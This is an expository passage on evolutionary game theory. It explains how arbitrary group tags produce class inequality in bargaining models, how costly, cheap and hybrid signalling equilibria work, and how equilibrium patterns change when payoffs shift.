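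Two-thirds Hawks in each group is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If the share in group 1 rises to 70%, Hawks in group 2 earn 0.3 less than Doves, so their share falls below two-thirds. That makes Hawk more profitable in group 1, where it spreads further. The increase isn't reversed, as it would be in a single population, because Hawks from the same group never meet each other.

Let u and v be the small distances of s₁ and s₂ from two-thirds. Near the equilibrium, the equations reduce to

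$$\frac{du}{dt}=-2v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-2u$$

Adding them shows that u + v shrinks, and subtracting them shows that u − v grows. A disturbance that affects both groups equally dies away, but any difference between them widens until one group is all Hawk and the other all Dove. Each Hawk then gets 12 and each Dove gets nothing, whereas everyone averaged 2 before. Total income triples because nobody fights, and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0 to 0.5.

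*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), which also tested this prediction on students, explains how the starting point determines which group dominates. Under the replicator equation, it is always the group that starts with more Hawks. If we assume only that the strategy with the higher payoff spreads at some speed, this is certain only when one group starts above two-thirds Hawks and the other below. If the groups start with 50% and 40% Hawks, Hawks at first increase in both, and the group that reaches two-thirds first will dominate. So the model predicts that one group will dominate, but to predict which one, we need to know the starting shares and perhaps the speeds.

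The result depends on people rarely meeting members of their own group. If they did so more than half the time and behaved the same way toward everyone, a small gap between the groups would close. Most real groups deal mainly with their own members, so lasting inequality between them requires people to treat the two groups differently.

### A tag that means nothing

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, gave simulated people this ability. Two agents each demand 30, 50 or 70 from a pie of 100, and as in Skyrms's cake game, both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and makes the demand that would have done best against those demands, though it occasionally chooses at random.

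When people have no visible differences, equal division is the only norm that can become established. But the population can also get stuck in a mixture of people who demand 70 percent of the pie and people who demand 30 percent, and they often fail to agree. In one run where this happened, the average share was only about a quarter of the pie.

Axtell and colleagues then gave every agent one of two tags, dark or light, and separate memories for each kind of opponent. The tags were unrelated to ability. In one run, with 50 agents of each kind and a memory of 20 encounters, a class system appeared within 225 periods. Agents divided the pie equally with their own kind, but when the two kinds met, dark agents demanded 70 and light agents demanded 30. A light agent that expects a demand of 70 will get nothing if it asks for more than 30, so it asks for 30, which confirms the dark agents' expectation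 that light agents will settle for little. In another run, dark agents again took the larger share from light agents and divided equally among themselves, but light agents failed to reach an equal norm with each other and made conflicting demands.

Axtell and colleagues report that equal division is nevertheless the most stable outcome in the very long run. It takes fewer accidents to upset the class system than to upset equal division. With a memory of 20, a dark agent in the class system stops demanding 70 once six of its last 20 light opponents have asked for 50, because a demand of 70 would then have averaged 49. Under equal division, an agent abandons 50 only after at least nine of its last 20 opponents have made unusual demands.

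Even so, these accidents have to happen to many agents at about the same time, and the expected wait grows exponentially with memory length and population size. With only 10 agents and a memory of 18, the move from the quarrelsome mixture to equal division took around a million periods on average. Axtell and colleagues didn't measure how long the class system with a divided lower group lasts, because it so rarely broke down even in small populations. People who live for a few thousand encounters may therefore never see the outcome that is stable in the long run.

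Deliberate resistance could work much faster. If a third of the light agents held out for half in every meeting, most dark agents would soon have seen six such demands and would do better by asking for half themselves. Until then, those who held out would get nothing instead of 30. The other light agents would benefit from their sacrifice.

Since the agents are identical, chance determines which tag ends up with 70. The model explains how a class division can form and persist without any difference in merit or power, but not why a particular group is at the bottom.

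### How reliable the tag has to be

In a 2019 book, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor identified three conditions for unfair conventions of this kind. There must be categories or tags, people must adjust their behaviour to a partner's tag, and they must learn from experience. Removing any of the three can disrupt the inequality.

In *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues let simulated agents change their group tags. The agents, "blues" and "reds", divided 10 units by demanding 4, 5 or 6, and copied successful members of their own group. When they also had a 2% chance each round of copying the tag of someone from either group, fair outcomes became much more common. Reds heading for the smaller share took on the blue tag, so agents could no longer tell whom to exploit. Tag changing had this effect when only the disadvantaged group could do it, but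 when only the advantaged group could, its members kept themselves distinct and the inequality remained.

In a second set of simulations, tags were fixed but sometimes gave the wrong impression. Blues had more power, in the sense that they got 3 if bargaining failed while reds got nothing. The share of runs that ended fairly was:

| How often the tag misleads | Fair outcomes |
|---|---|
| Never | 26% |
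| For a quarter of meetings with reds | 43% |
| For a quarter of meetings with blues | 88% |

The last two rows differ because blues lose out when they are mistaken for reds. A blue who demands 6 but looks like a red will often meet another demand of 6, and the deal fails, whereas a red who passes for a blue does the blues little harm.

These results suggest that inequality based on dress or accent should be easier to disrupt than inequality based on skin colour. But this holds only if people have no other way to identify each other. In a village where everyone knows everyone's parents, a change of clothes would make no difference.

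### Which group gets the larger share

Unequal power makes the outcome more predictable. Power here means only a higher income when bargaining fails, so a group could gain it from savings or other employment as well as from the ability to threaten. When tags were reliable and blues received 3 if bargaining failed, blues got the larger share in more than 70% of runs. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues also found that blues got the larger share more often as their power advantage increased.

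The philosopher Justin Bruner showed in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* that a minority can end up with less purely because it is small, even without a difference in power. In Nautilus' *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor gives the example of a community that is 10% women. If people meet at random, women deal with men in 90% of their encounters, while men deal with women in only 10% of theirs. Women therefore learn to bargain with men much faster than men learn to bargain with women.

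Learning fast can be a disadvantage. To see why, suppose the middle demand is removed, leaving only 4 and 6. Asking for 6 yields more on average only if fewer than a third of the other group also ask for 6. From most random starting points, more than a third do, so people in both groups begin switching to 4. The share asking for 6 falls below a third first in the group that learns faster. Asking for 6 then yields more for the slower group, so its members stop switching.

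If the demands are 1 and 9 instead, asking for 9 pays better unless more than eight-ninths of the other group also ask for 9. Both groups then usually become more demanding at first, and the faster group reaches the high demand first. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) reports the same reversal with three demands. The faster group tended to lose when the low demand was 4 out of 10, but to gain when it was below 3.

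The effect has limits. In the game with demands of 4 and 6, under the replicator equation, even a group that adjusted instantly would get the smaller share from only two-thirds of starting points, compared with half if both groups learned at the same speed. The effect also disappears in models of very large populations whose members switch to the best reply, because both groups then adapt equally quickly. But O'Connor found it in simulations of finite groups with limited memories, where risk aversion and a preference for one's own group made it stronger.

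A minority's size therefore affects its odds of ending up with a low share, but whether it raises or lowers them depends on the stakes. Anyone using size to explain a real minority's low share would have to measure those stakes first, since the theory can also predict the opposite. O'Connor recommends explicit social rules as a remedy. With a fixed pay scale, for example, there would be no bargain for either group to learn.

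### Copying the successful among one's own

In the bargaining models, a group gets less because it asks for less. Henrich and Boyd (2008), in *Division of Labor, Economic Specialization, and the Evolution of Social Stratification*, instead ask why people in badly paid occupations don't switch to well-paid ones.

Two people who do different jobs, such as trading and farming, produce a surplus G together. The person in the better job gets a fraction γ of it and the other gets the rest. Two people with the same job produce no surplus. Each person belongs to one of two groups, works with someone from the other group, and copies successful people, usually from their own group. The mixing rate m measures how much people or ideas move between the groups.

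The better job pays more only while fewer than a fraction γ of the other group do it. This is the two-population Hawk–Dove game in another form, with mixing added. Near the equal state, copying widens any gap between the groups at a rate of βGγ(1 − γ), where β measures how strongly people respond to differences in income. Mixing closes the gap at a rate of 2m. Lasting stratification therefore requires

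$$\beta G\gamma(1-\gamma) > 2m$$

With β = 0.01, a surplus of 50 and a 70–30 split, the groups specialise if m is below 5.25%. Raising the surplus to 80 raises that limit to 8.4%. Changing the split of the original surplus to 90–10 lowers the limit to 2.25%. A less equal split between individuals therefore makes division into classes less likely, because the better job is so attractive that many people in both groups take it up.

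Stable inequality may leave the people at the bottom better or worse off than equality would. With a 70–30 split and a surplus of 50, everyone in the equal state earns an average of 10.5 above the baseline, because people often meet someone with the same job. If the groups specialise completely, the upper group earns 35 above the baseline and the lower group 15, so even the lower group does better than under equality. A member of the lower group who switched alone to the better job would earn only the baseline, because all their partners already do that job. In Hawk–Dove, by contrast, the losing group falls from 2 to 0.

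The stratification would end if the groups mixed enough or the surplus fell far enough. Henrich and Boyd found that migration toward the richer group instead made stratification possible under a wider range of conditions. The groups start with the same abilities, so which one ends up on top depends on early differences between them.

Henrich and Boyd apply the model to occupational castes in Pakistan's Swat Valley, whose members marry within their caste but trade with the others. They present the model as an explanation that needs no coercion. The mathematics supports this when the mixing rate is low, but the model takes that rate as given. If the upper caste punishes people who marry or train across caste lines, coercion is still part of the explanation.

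### Producers and scroungers

Biologists use the producer–scrounger game to model animals that either find food or take it from others that have found it. A producer eats part of each find, the "finder's share", before any others arrive. Scroungers do well when they are rare, but as they multiply there is less food to take. In *An evolutionary perspective on social inequality and health disparities*, Wells (2023) calculates that at equilibrium 85% of the group are producers if the finder's share is 80% of the food, but only 45% are producers if the share is 40%. With the smaller share, both producers and scroungers eat less because the group finds less food.

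Wells uses the producer-scrounger game to explain exploitation by class, caste, race and gender. But at equilibrium producers and scroungers do equally well, just as Hawks and Doves do in a single population. The game explains why scroungers exist and roughly how many there will be. To explain lasting exploitation, Wells adds that scroungers gain power over producers, and that societies use categories such as race to assign people to the producer's role. Most of the explanation depends on these additions, which aren't in the equations.

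Wells also uses the most deprived tenth of English neighbourhoods to approximate producers and the least deprived tenth to approximate scroungers. People in the poorest areas have lower birth weights and shorter lives, but this would be true whether the wealth of the richest areas came from exploitation, inheritance or well-paid work. The account gives some indication of who will scrounge, as larger fish do more often among coho salmon, but it doesn't predict which race or caste a society will assign to production. The exploitation would weaken if producers could leave, or could keep more of what they make.

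A model can prevent people from switching roles by letting past victories affect future ones. In *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020) simulated groups of eight who worked on a joint project and then fought over the proceeds. Everyone started at the same rank, then rose with each win and fell with each loss. The higher-ranked fighter won 90% of the time.

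In the model Lozano and colleagues used, a few early wins were enough to fix the order of ranks permanently. The lower half of the population did the joint work, while the upper half mostly contributed nothing and took the proceeds. When they limited how far apart ranks could grow, people moved up and down again, although upper and lower classes remained. Who ends up on top is a matter of luck. The model assumes that people win fights because of their rank, which is reasonable if high rank brings allies or weapons, but less so if a fight depends only on strength.

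### Leaders people choose to follow

Hierarchy can also begin by benefiting the people at the bottom. In *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, Powers and Lehmann (2014) simulate groups that may produce a surplus by working together, for instance by digging irrigation canals. Coordination becomes harder as a group grows, but a leader makes it easier. In one version, a group of 20 succeeds 82% of the time with a leader and 14% without one.

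The leader keeps part of the surplus. At these odds, and with the group's size held fixed, a leader could take up to about 83% and still leave followers better off than in a leaderless group. If leaderless groups succeeded 67% of the time, followers would be worse off once the leader took more than about 18%. In the simulations, a preference for leaders spread when leadership greatly improved output, but not when the improvement was small.

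The model assumes this advantage without explaining where it comes from. A later model, in *From disorganized equality to efficient hierarchy*, offers a mechanism. Large groups have trouble reaching decisions, but do so more easily when some members have more influence than others. In the paper's simulations, that benefit alone was enough to produce large hierarchical groups.

People who choose to follow a leader may later lose the option of living without one. In Powers and Lehmann's simulations, the surplus allowed groups to grow from about 40 people to as many as 80. The larger groups then crowded out people in the same area who wanted to live without a leader. When the surplus did little to increase group size, hierarchy appeared but didn't last.

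How much leaders took depended on how easily followers could go elsewhere. When followers could move freely, leaders who took too much lost them, so leaders evolved to share most of the surplus. Leaders took more when moving was difficult, because followers would tolerate more. Making it easier to leave would therefore reduce the inequality without necessarily ending leadership.

In the model, the first leader is chosen at random from those who accept hierarchy. But leaders who keep more of the surplus have more children, so one of their descendants is more likely to lead next. The model therefore predicts that some family will gain an advantage, but not which one. It assumes that children inherit their parents' attitudes to leadership. Powers and Lehmann expect faster learning to give similar results, but they did not simulate it.

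In *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022) present a model in which leaders change every generation. They distinguish groups with no leader, groups whose leaders come and go, and groups with one long-term leader. They link transitions between these types to inequalities in people's relationships, and point to food storage and weapons as technologies that let one person control large quantities of resources.

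Biologists and economists call a subordinate's alternatives, such as joining another group or settling empty land, "outside options". According to *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* (Smith, Smith and Codding, 2023), moving away is less likely to succeed where population density is high. Powers and Lehmann's model keeps the penalty for moving fixed as groups grow. If growth made it harder to find somewhere else to live, successful leaders would gradually reduce their followers' ability to leave, and could take more than the model predicts.

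## Models of costly and cheap signals

In the bargaining models, people base their demands on a tag that everyone can see. Ability, wealth and commitment are harder to see, so people judge them from signals that others choose to show, such as a diploma, an expensive watch or a long religious fast. Anyone who would gain from being thought able, rich or committed has a reason to show the same signal. If they all do, observers learn nothing from it and can ignore it.

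Game theorists classify the possible outcomes by how much observers learn. In a separating equilibrium, different types of people send different signals, so observers can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, everyone sends the same signal, so observers learn nothing from it. In a hybrid equilibrium, some people signal honestly and others bluff, so a signal is evidence of a person's type but doesn't prove it.

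### Signals that nobody wants to fake

A costless signal can be honest if the sender and the receiver want the same thing. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a message, a receiver chooses an action, and both benefit if the action suits the state. Any code works as long as both sides use it. The only ESSs are codes that convey the state perfectly.

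Even here, populations don't always reach a perfect code. Huttegger and Zollman report that with two equally likely states, nearly every starting population reaches one under the replicator equation. If one state occurs nine times in ten, a perfect code is far from guaranteed, because receivers who ignore all messages and prepare for the common state are already right 90% of the time. With three equally likely states, 5% of simulated populations settled on a code that conveyed only part of the information. When players on a grid deal only with their neighbours, areas with different codes can persist side by side, like dialects.

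### Diplomas that teach nothing

In the early 1970s, the economist Michael Spence studied a harder case, in which job applicants know their own ability, employers don't, and every applicant wants to seem able. Penn and Számadó (2019) explain in *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of signalling theory, that Spence set aside traits that applicants can't fake, such as height. He asked how employers could learn about applicants' ability from their education, even if education made nobody better at the job.

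Suppose employers pay 10 more to people they believe are able. A unit of education costs an able person 1, counting money, time and effort, and costs anyone else 2. If employers require y units, an able applicant gains 10 − y by getting them and any other applicant gains 10 − 2y. Any requirement between 5 and 10 therefore separates the two groups.

| Cost per unit (able people / others) | Requirements that separate them | What able people spend at the lowest of these |
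|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 / 1 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| 1 / 1 | None | – |

If the cost of education halved for both able and less able applicants, employers could still tell them apart by requiring more education. Able applicants would then get twice as much education for the same total cost, and employers would learn exactly what they learned before. If the cost were the same for both groups, employers could no longer tell them apart, because any requirement worth meeting for an able applicant would be worth meeting for the others too. Spence wrote that a signal can't distinguish applicants "unless the costs of signalling are negatively correlated with productive capability".

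A signal with a maximum level fails sooner as costs fall. If nobody can get more than 8 units, employers can separate applicants at the original costs but not after the costs halve, because 8 units would then cost the less able only 8, for a gain of 10. Suppose employers respond by paying diploma holders according to the share of them who are able. If fewer than 80% of all applicants are able, the result is a hybrid equilibrium, in which just enough less able applicants get diplomas to lower the premium from 10 to 8, so that 80% of holders are able. If costs halve again and half of all applicants are able, everyone gets a diploma, and employers learn nothing from it.

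Separation can also make every applicant worse off. If 70% of applicants are able and there are no diplomas, employers who can't tell applicants apart will pay everyone a premium of 7. With a diploma requirement of 5, able applicants end up with 5 and the others with nothing.

A signal that costs both groups the same can still separate them if the more able gain more from being believed. Suppose each unit of the signal costs everyone 1, and being believed is worth 10 to the more able but only 4 to the less able, because their employer soon finds out and dismisses them. Any requirement between 4 and 10 units then separates the groups.

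### The handicap principle

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail attracts females because it is a burden. A male that has survived with a large tail has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed. Zahavi later extended this "handicap principle" to all signals, arguing that they are reliable because they are wasteful. The economist Thorstein Veblen had explained the luxuries of the rich in much the same way in 1899.

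Several models soon showed that Zahavi's original version didn't work, because a female who chooses a burdened male gets good genes for her offspring, but her sons also inherit the burden. In 1977 Zahavi added the idea that males adjust their displays to their condition and that a display of a given size burdens a weak male more than a strong one.

Alan Grafen turned Zahavi's idea into a mathematical model in 1990. Each male chooses how much to display, and females judge his quality by it. Extra display reduces a weak male's chances of survival more than a strong male's, so stronger males display more, and females who prefer larger displays get better mates. Grafen concluded that Zahavi was right. Maynard Smith, who had long been a critic, apologised to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society. Penn and Számadó consider Grafen's model nearly identical to Spence's, although Grafen called the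 economists' models "fundamentally different".

### A child that may be hungry

In 1991, Maynard Smith reduced the problem to a small game, which he called the Sir Philip Sidney game after the Elizabethan soldier and poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded man. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes it as an exchange between a parent and a child. The child knows whether it is needy or healthy, but the parent doesn't. The child can send a signal at a cost of c. The parent then either keeps a resource, such as food, or gives it to the child at a cost of d. The resource is worth a to a needy child and b to a healthy one. Because they are relatives, each counts the other's gains and losses at a fraction k of their full value.

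Honest signalling requires the parent to want to feed only needy children, which means

$$ka \ge d \ge kb$$

It also requires that a needy child be willing to pay for the signal and a healthy child be unwilling:

$$a \ge c + kd \ge b$$

The term kd appears because the child takes the parent's loss into account.

Let a = 0.8, b = 0.3, k = 0.5 and d = 0.3. Giving food costs the parent 0.3. The parent values the benefit to a needy child at 0.4 and to a healthy child at 0.15, so it wants to feed only the needy one. Either child counts the parent's loss as 0.15, so the net gain from being fed is 0.65 for a needy child and 0.15 for a healthy one. A signal that costs both children the same amount will therefore deter the healthy child but not the needy one if that cost is between 0.15 and 0.65.

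The cost of honesty can exceed its benefits. Quanta Magazine (2013) relates how the biologist Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues showed in 1997 that parent and child may both be better off without the signal. Suppose 80% of children are needy, so that a parent with no information would feed every child. With the numbers above, and a payoff of 1 for anyone who has the resource and has paid nothing, the averages, including each one's share in the other's payoff, are:

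| | Child | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent always gives, and nobody signals** | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| **Honest signals at the lowest possible cost, 0.15** | 1.20 | 1.17 |

The result depends on how common need is. If only half of children are needy, a parent with no information gives nothing, and parent and child both do better with honest signals at that cost.

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, a study of the same game, most simulated agents learned by trial and error to give and receive without any signal when the payoffs allowed it. They did so less reliably as the payoffs approached the point where this arrangement stops being the best.

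### Bluffing when the signal is too cheap

If the signal costs less than 0.15, healthy children gain by sending it too, and honest signalling is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose a third of children are needy. If every child signals, parents do best to ignore the signals. But healthy children who bluff then bear the signal's cost and get nothing in return, so bluffing declines. As it declines, a signal becomes better evidence of need, parents start responding again, and bluffing again benefits healthy children.

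In the hybrid equilibrium between these extremes, all needy children and some healthy children signal, and parents respond to only some signals. Parents are indifferent between giving and refusing when 60% of signals come from needy children, because the average benefit to the child is then 0.6, and half of that equals the parent's cost. If there are twice as many healthy children as needy ones, the share is 60% when a third of the healthy children bluff. Healthy children are indifferent between signaling and staying silent when the chance of a response is c/0.15.

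| Cost of the signal | Healthy children who signal | Signals that parents respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.65 | None | All |
| 0.10 | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Just above 0 | 1 in 3 | Almost none |

Bluffing jumps from zero to one in three once the signal's cost falls below 0.15. As the cost falls further, bluffing stays at that level while the parents' response keeps falling. The share of bluffers doesn't change because it has to keep parents indifferent, and the child's cost doesn't affect the parents' payoffs. In the diploma example, by contrast, employers can reduce the premium gradually, and cheaper education brings in more bluffers. To find out whether a real signal is losing its value, researchers would therefore need to measure how people respond to it as well as how many people fake it.

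The hybrid equilibrium isn't an ESS, because both sides mix strategies that do equally well. Under the replicator equation, nearby populations cycle around it, with bluffing and trust rising and falling in turn.

### Which outcome populations reach

Few starting populations reach honest signalling in some versions of this game, even when it is the only ESS. Huttegger and Zollman found that pooling was the more likely outcome. They also found that the hybrid equilibrium in similar games with a cheaper signal had a significantly larger basin of attraction than the honest ESS.

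Those results came from particular payoffs, so Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest signalling was an equilibrium and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, the basin of honest signalling was extremely small. Populations were more likely to become honest when the signal's cost was only slightly above the minimum needed for honesty.

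Kane and Zollman then gave the child a choice between an expensive signal that could support honesty and a cheap one that couldn't. In the vast majority of random versions, populations were more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium with the cheap signal than honesty with the expensive one. The hybrid equilibrium did poorly only when the cheap signal cost almost nothing, probably because the equilibrium is then very close to the state in which parents never respond.

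Spence's education model behaves similarly. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner found that populations were unlikely to reach a separating equilibrium, whether strategies spread by the replicator equation or individuals switched to the best reply. Partly honest mixtures were much more important to the dynamics.

These simulations are only weak evidence about how common partial honesty is in nature, because real payoffs and starting populations aren't random draws. In a 2013 paper that Kane and Zollman cite, Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger warned that in field data a hybrid equilibrium may look like honest signalling with errors. They suggested checking whether senders differ in honesty and receivers in responsiveness, as the hybrid equilibrium predicts.

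### Honesty without waste

Penn and Számadó argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They say costly signals can evolve only despite their costs, never because of them. Richard Dawkins made this objection in 1976, pointing out that Zahavi's logic should favour males with only one leg and one eye. Penn and Számadó accept Grafen's equations but think he misinterpreted them. The males in his model invest as much in display as benefits them, which is efficient, and they stay honest because exaggerating would be costly.

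In the diploma example, suppose employers require 6 units of study. If able people enjoy studying so much that they would take the course even if nobody ever saw the diploma, the signal has no net cost for them. The diploma is still honest, because earning it would cost less able people 12 and gain them only 10.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove a general version for signallers whose quality varies by degree. Let z be the amount of a resource that a signaller of quality q asks for, ẑ the amount that the receiver would want to give it, and B the benefit of getting the resource. When costs and benefits add up, the signaller's payoff near an honest equilibrium is approximately

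$$w = B(\hat z) + D(q) - \varepsilon (z-\hat z)^2$$

Here D(q) is what an honest signaller gains or loses by signalling, and ε is a positive number. The last term makes it costly to ask for too much. D(q) does not depend on how much the signaller asks for, so it does not affect the choice between honesty and exaggeration. It can be negative, zero or positive. Számadó and colleagues show that honest signals can also be free or beneficial when costs and benefits are multiplied together, as they are if display affects survival and survival affects mating.

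This disproves the claim that honest signals must be wasteful, but many may still be costly. Grafen assumed that larger signals cost more and that the lowest-quality males don't signal and bear no cost. Honest signals are costly under those assumptions, and Penn and Számadó concede that the one about the lowest-quality males may be realistic. The peacock's tail is less of a handicap than Zahavi supposed. Számadó and colleagues cite a study in which peacocks with longer trains took off faster.

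Defenders of costly signalling now make the more limited claim that some signals become handicaps but don't have to begin as handicaps. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) starts from traits that already vary with quality for other reasons, as body size might. Observers can use such a trait as a cue, and selection may then exaggerate it until it becomes costly.

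Punishing liars can also keep a free signal honest. The biologist Magnus Enquist showed this in 1985 with a model of animals that announce whether they are strong or weak before a fight. Suppose the prize is worth 12, weak animals yield to those that claim to be strong, and two that admit to being weak get 6 each. A weak animal that claims to be strong wins the full 12 against a weak opponent that admits it, but a strong opponent attacks it and it loses 18. Bluffing is the better choice only if fewer than a quarter of opponents are strong. Above that share, the risk of attack keeps weak animals honest, and honest animals lose nothing by signaling.

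A claim to be a doctor works similarly if people who lie about it risk being caught. If liars become harder to catch, the claim can stop being reliable even though it takes no less effort to make than before.

In HUN-REN's *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, István Zachar, who co-wrote the 2023 proof, proposes asking what a particular person would have to give up to fake a human signal. A watch has the same price for a banker and a clerk, but the clerk might have to give up a year's rent to buy it.

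### Running to stay in place

When a display is meant to show wealth, rising incomes make it easier to afford. The economists Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko (2004) studied the consequences in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*. In their model, people care about ordinary consumption and about their rank in spending on a visible status good. Richer people spend more on it in equilibrium, so the ranking by display matches the ranking by income.

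A simplified version shows how this works. Incomes range evenly from 0 to 100, and a family's satisfaction is the money it has left after display, multiplied by the share of families that it outspends on display. If all the others spend half their income on display, a family with 60 that spends x on display has a satisfaction of

$$(60-x)\times\frac{2x}{100}$$

Satisfaction is highest at x = 30, half the family's income. At that level, the family outspends 60% of the others and has a satisfaction of 18. Spending 40 would raise its rank to 80% but lower its satisfaction to 16. If every family cut its display by nine-tenths, the ranking would be the same and everyone would have more left to live on. But each family could then gain rank by spending only a little more, so the cut wouldn't last.

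If every income doubles, the family that had 60 now has 120, spends 60 on display and still outspends 60% of the others. A family whose income stayed at 60 would outspend only 30%, and its satisfaction would fall from 18 to 9. If every family instead received an extra 100, the one that began with 60 would spend 130 of its 160 on display and have 30 left, as before. The whole increase goes to display in this case because, in the simplified version, a family that outranks nobody gets no satisfaction, however much it has to live on.

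Hopkins and Kornienko found more generally that almost everyone spends more on status in a richer society, and that a person with any given income is worse off there. Greater equality also makes the poor worse off in their model, because a person with a given low income then outranks fewer people. The kind of equilibrium stays the same in all these cases, since observers can still infer income from display.

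### Why a watch and not a sash

These models take the status good as given, as Veblen did. Penn and Számadó point out that he didn't explain why the rich buy luxuries instead of useful things that the poor can't afford either. In 1995, the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained why fashions end. A fashionable item becomes less informative as people of lower status adopt it, and those at the top then move on to another. But his model doesn't explain why people choose a particular item in the first place.

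In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) attribute that choice to imitation. They propose that people learn what is appropriate for someone like them by watching others, and then copy them. A necktie can come to mean professionalism because enough people have seen professionals wear one, though a sash might have served as well. The meaning can change as examples accumulate. Long working hours, once a sign of low rank, can now signal ambition.

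Cross and colleagues tested this with simulated people controlled by large language models. Over five days, these agents shopped in a market and then went on first dates, where they could talk and see each other's clothes and accessories. Prices of Chanel handbags, Rolex watches and Labubu dolls rose sharply, and demand for the dolls increased as they became more expensive. Without the dates, prices stayed flat and the agents bought fewer status goods.

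Invented products showed the same pattern, so the fame of real brands can't be the whole explanation. When Cross and colleagues kept prices at their initial level, the agents bought even more status goods, so rising prices weren't causing the demand. In further simulations, "influencer" agents who approved of some choices and criticised others created separate subcultures with their own tastes.

The simulations are good evidence that visibility and imitation are enough to turn an object into a status symbol, at least among language-model agents. But language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people admiring and copying each other's possessions. Using an invented brand doesn't remove that influence, so the simulations can't explain how people acquired the habit.

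An object's popularity among the agents also does not establish that it reveals anything about its owner. Imitation could make a cheap doll as desirable as an expensive watch, but whether observers can infer wealth from either still depends on what a poorer person would have to give up to own one.

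## What theory says when payoffs change

In Spence's model, when the cost of education halves, able applicants get twice as much of it, and employers learn the same things about applicants as before. When the cost becomes the same for everybody, employers can no longer use diplomas to tell applicants apart. The first change moves an equilibrium, while the second removes one. A game's pattern of equilibria is their number, kind and stability. A change in payoffs keeps the "underlying shape" of a situation if it leaves this pattern unchanged.

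With two strategies in a single population whose members meet at random, two comparisons determine the pattern, apart from exact ties:

| | B does better than A when B is rare | B does worse than A when B is rare |
|---|---|---|
| **A does better than B when A is rare** | A and B coexist in a stable mixture | Everyone ends up with A |
| **A does worse than B when A is rare** | Everyone ends up with B | Everyone ends up with A or everyone with B, depending on the start |

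Hawk–Dove belongs in the top left and the coordination game in the bottom right. A change in payoffs alters the pattern only if it reverses one of the two comparisons. Any other change, however large, only shifts the proportions in the mixture or the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

### More and less dangerous fights

In Hawk–Dove, a rare Hawk always does better than the Doves around it, and a rare Dove does better than the Hawks around it as long as the harm from an injury (C) is greater than the value of the prize (V). So when payoffs change, the population remains a mix of the two as long as C is still greater than V, with Hawks making up V/C of it. The expected harm per encounter is then V²/C, the chance that two Hawks meet (V²/C²) multiplied by the harm from an injury (C).

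| Prize V | Injury C | Share of Hawks | Expected harm per encounter | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 2/3 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 36 | 1/3 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 36 | 2/3 | 16 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | All | 12 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | All | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 18 | All | 18 | 1 |

Doubling the harm done by an injury, C, from 18 to 36 halves the share of Hawks. It also halves the total harm, because only one meeting in nine is now between two Hawks, instead of four in nine. If C instead falls from 18 to 12, perhaps because of better medicine, people fight so much more often that the total harm rises from 8 to 12. Below 12, everyone fights, so milder injuries reduce the total harm.

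If the prize and the injury both double, the share of Hawks doesn't change. Someone who counted fights would see no difference, even though each fight now does twice as much damage.

The pattern changes when the prize (V) is at least as large as the injury (C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this case aside because Hawk then does better than Dove against every opponent. With a prize of 20 and an injury of 18, a Hawk among Hawks averages 1 and a Dove among them gets nothing. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would average 10 if all were Doves.

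This change of pattern is gradual. At V = 17 about 94% of the population are already Hawks, so an observer would see only the last few Doves disappear. A rise in the prize from 2 to 16 takes the share of Hawks from 11% to 89% without changing the pattern. The size of a change in behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether the pattern has changed. The change is also easy to reverse. If the prize falls back to 12, a few Doves are enough to start the population's return to two-thirds Hawks.

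The same payoffs have very different effects when two groups meet only each other and one has come to dominate. Everyone in the upper group plays Hawk and everyone in the lower group plays Dove, so nobody gets hurt, and raising C from 18 to 36 makes no difference. If V rises from 12 to 17, the upper group gets richer but everyone behaves as before. At V = 20, however, a member of the lower group who fights back averages 1 instead of 0. Once the whole lower group fights back, the upper group's average falls from 20 to 1. Researchers watching this society as V rose to 17 would have seen no sign that its order was about to break down.

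### Temporary benefits with lasting effects

In the coordination game from the beginning, two people who both choose A get 4 each, two who both choose B get 3 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. Suppose that A now also brings its user a private benefit of d, whatever the other person chooses. It could be a subsidy or a saving from a new technology. If a share x of the population chooses A, then A earns 4x + d and B earns 3(1 − x). They are equal at

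$$x = \frac{3-d}{7}$$

Raising d, the benefit of using A, to 2 lowers the boundary from 43% to 14%, but a population in which everyone uses B keeps using it, because the first person to switch would get 2 instead of 3. Once d passes 3, even the first person gains by switching, and the population moves to A. If d later returns to 0, the boundary goes back to 43%, but everyone now uses A and keeps using it. Only a penalty of more than 4 on using A would make people abandon it.

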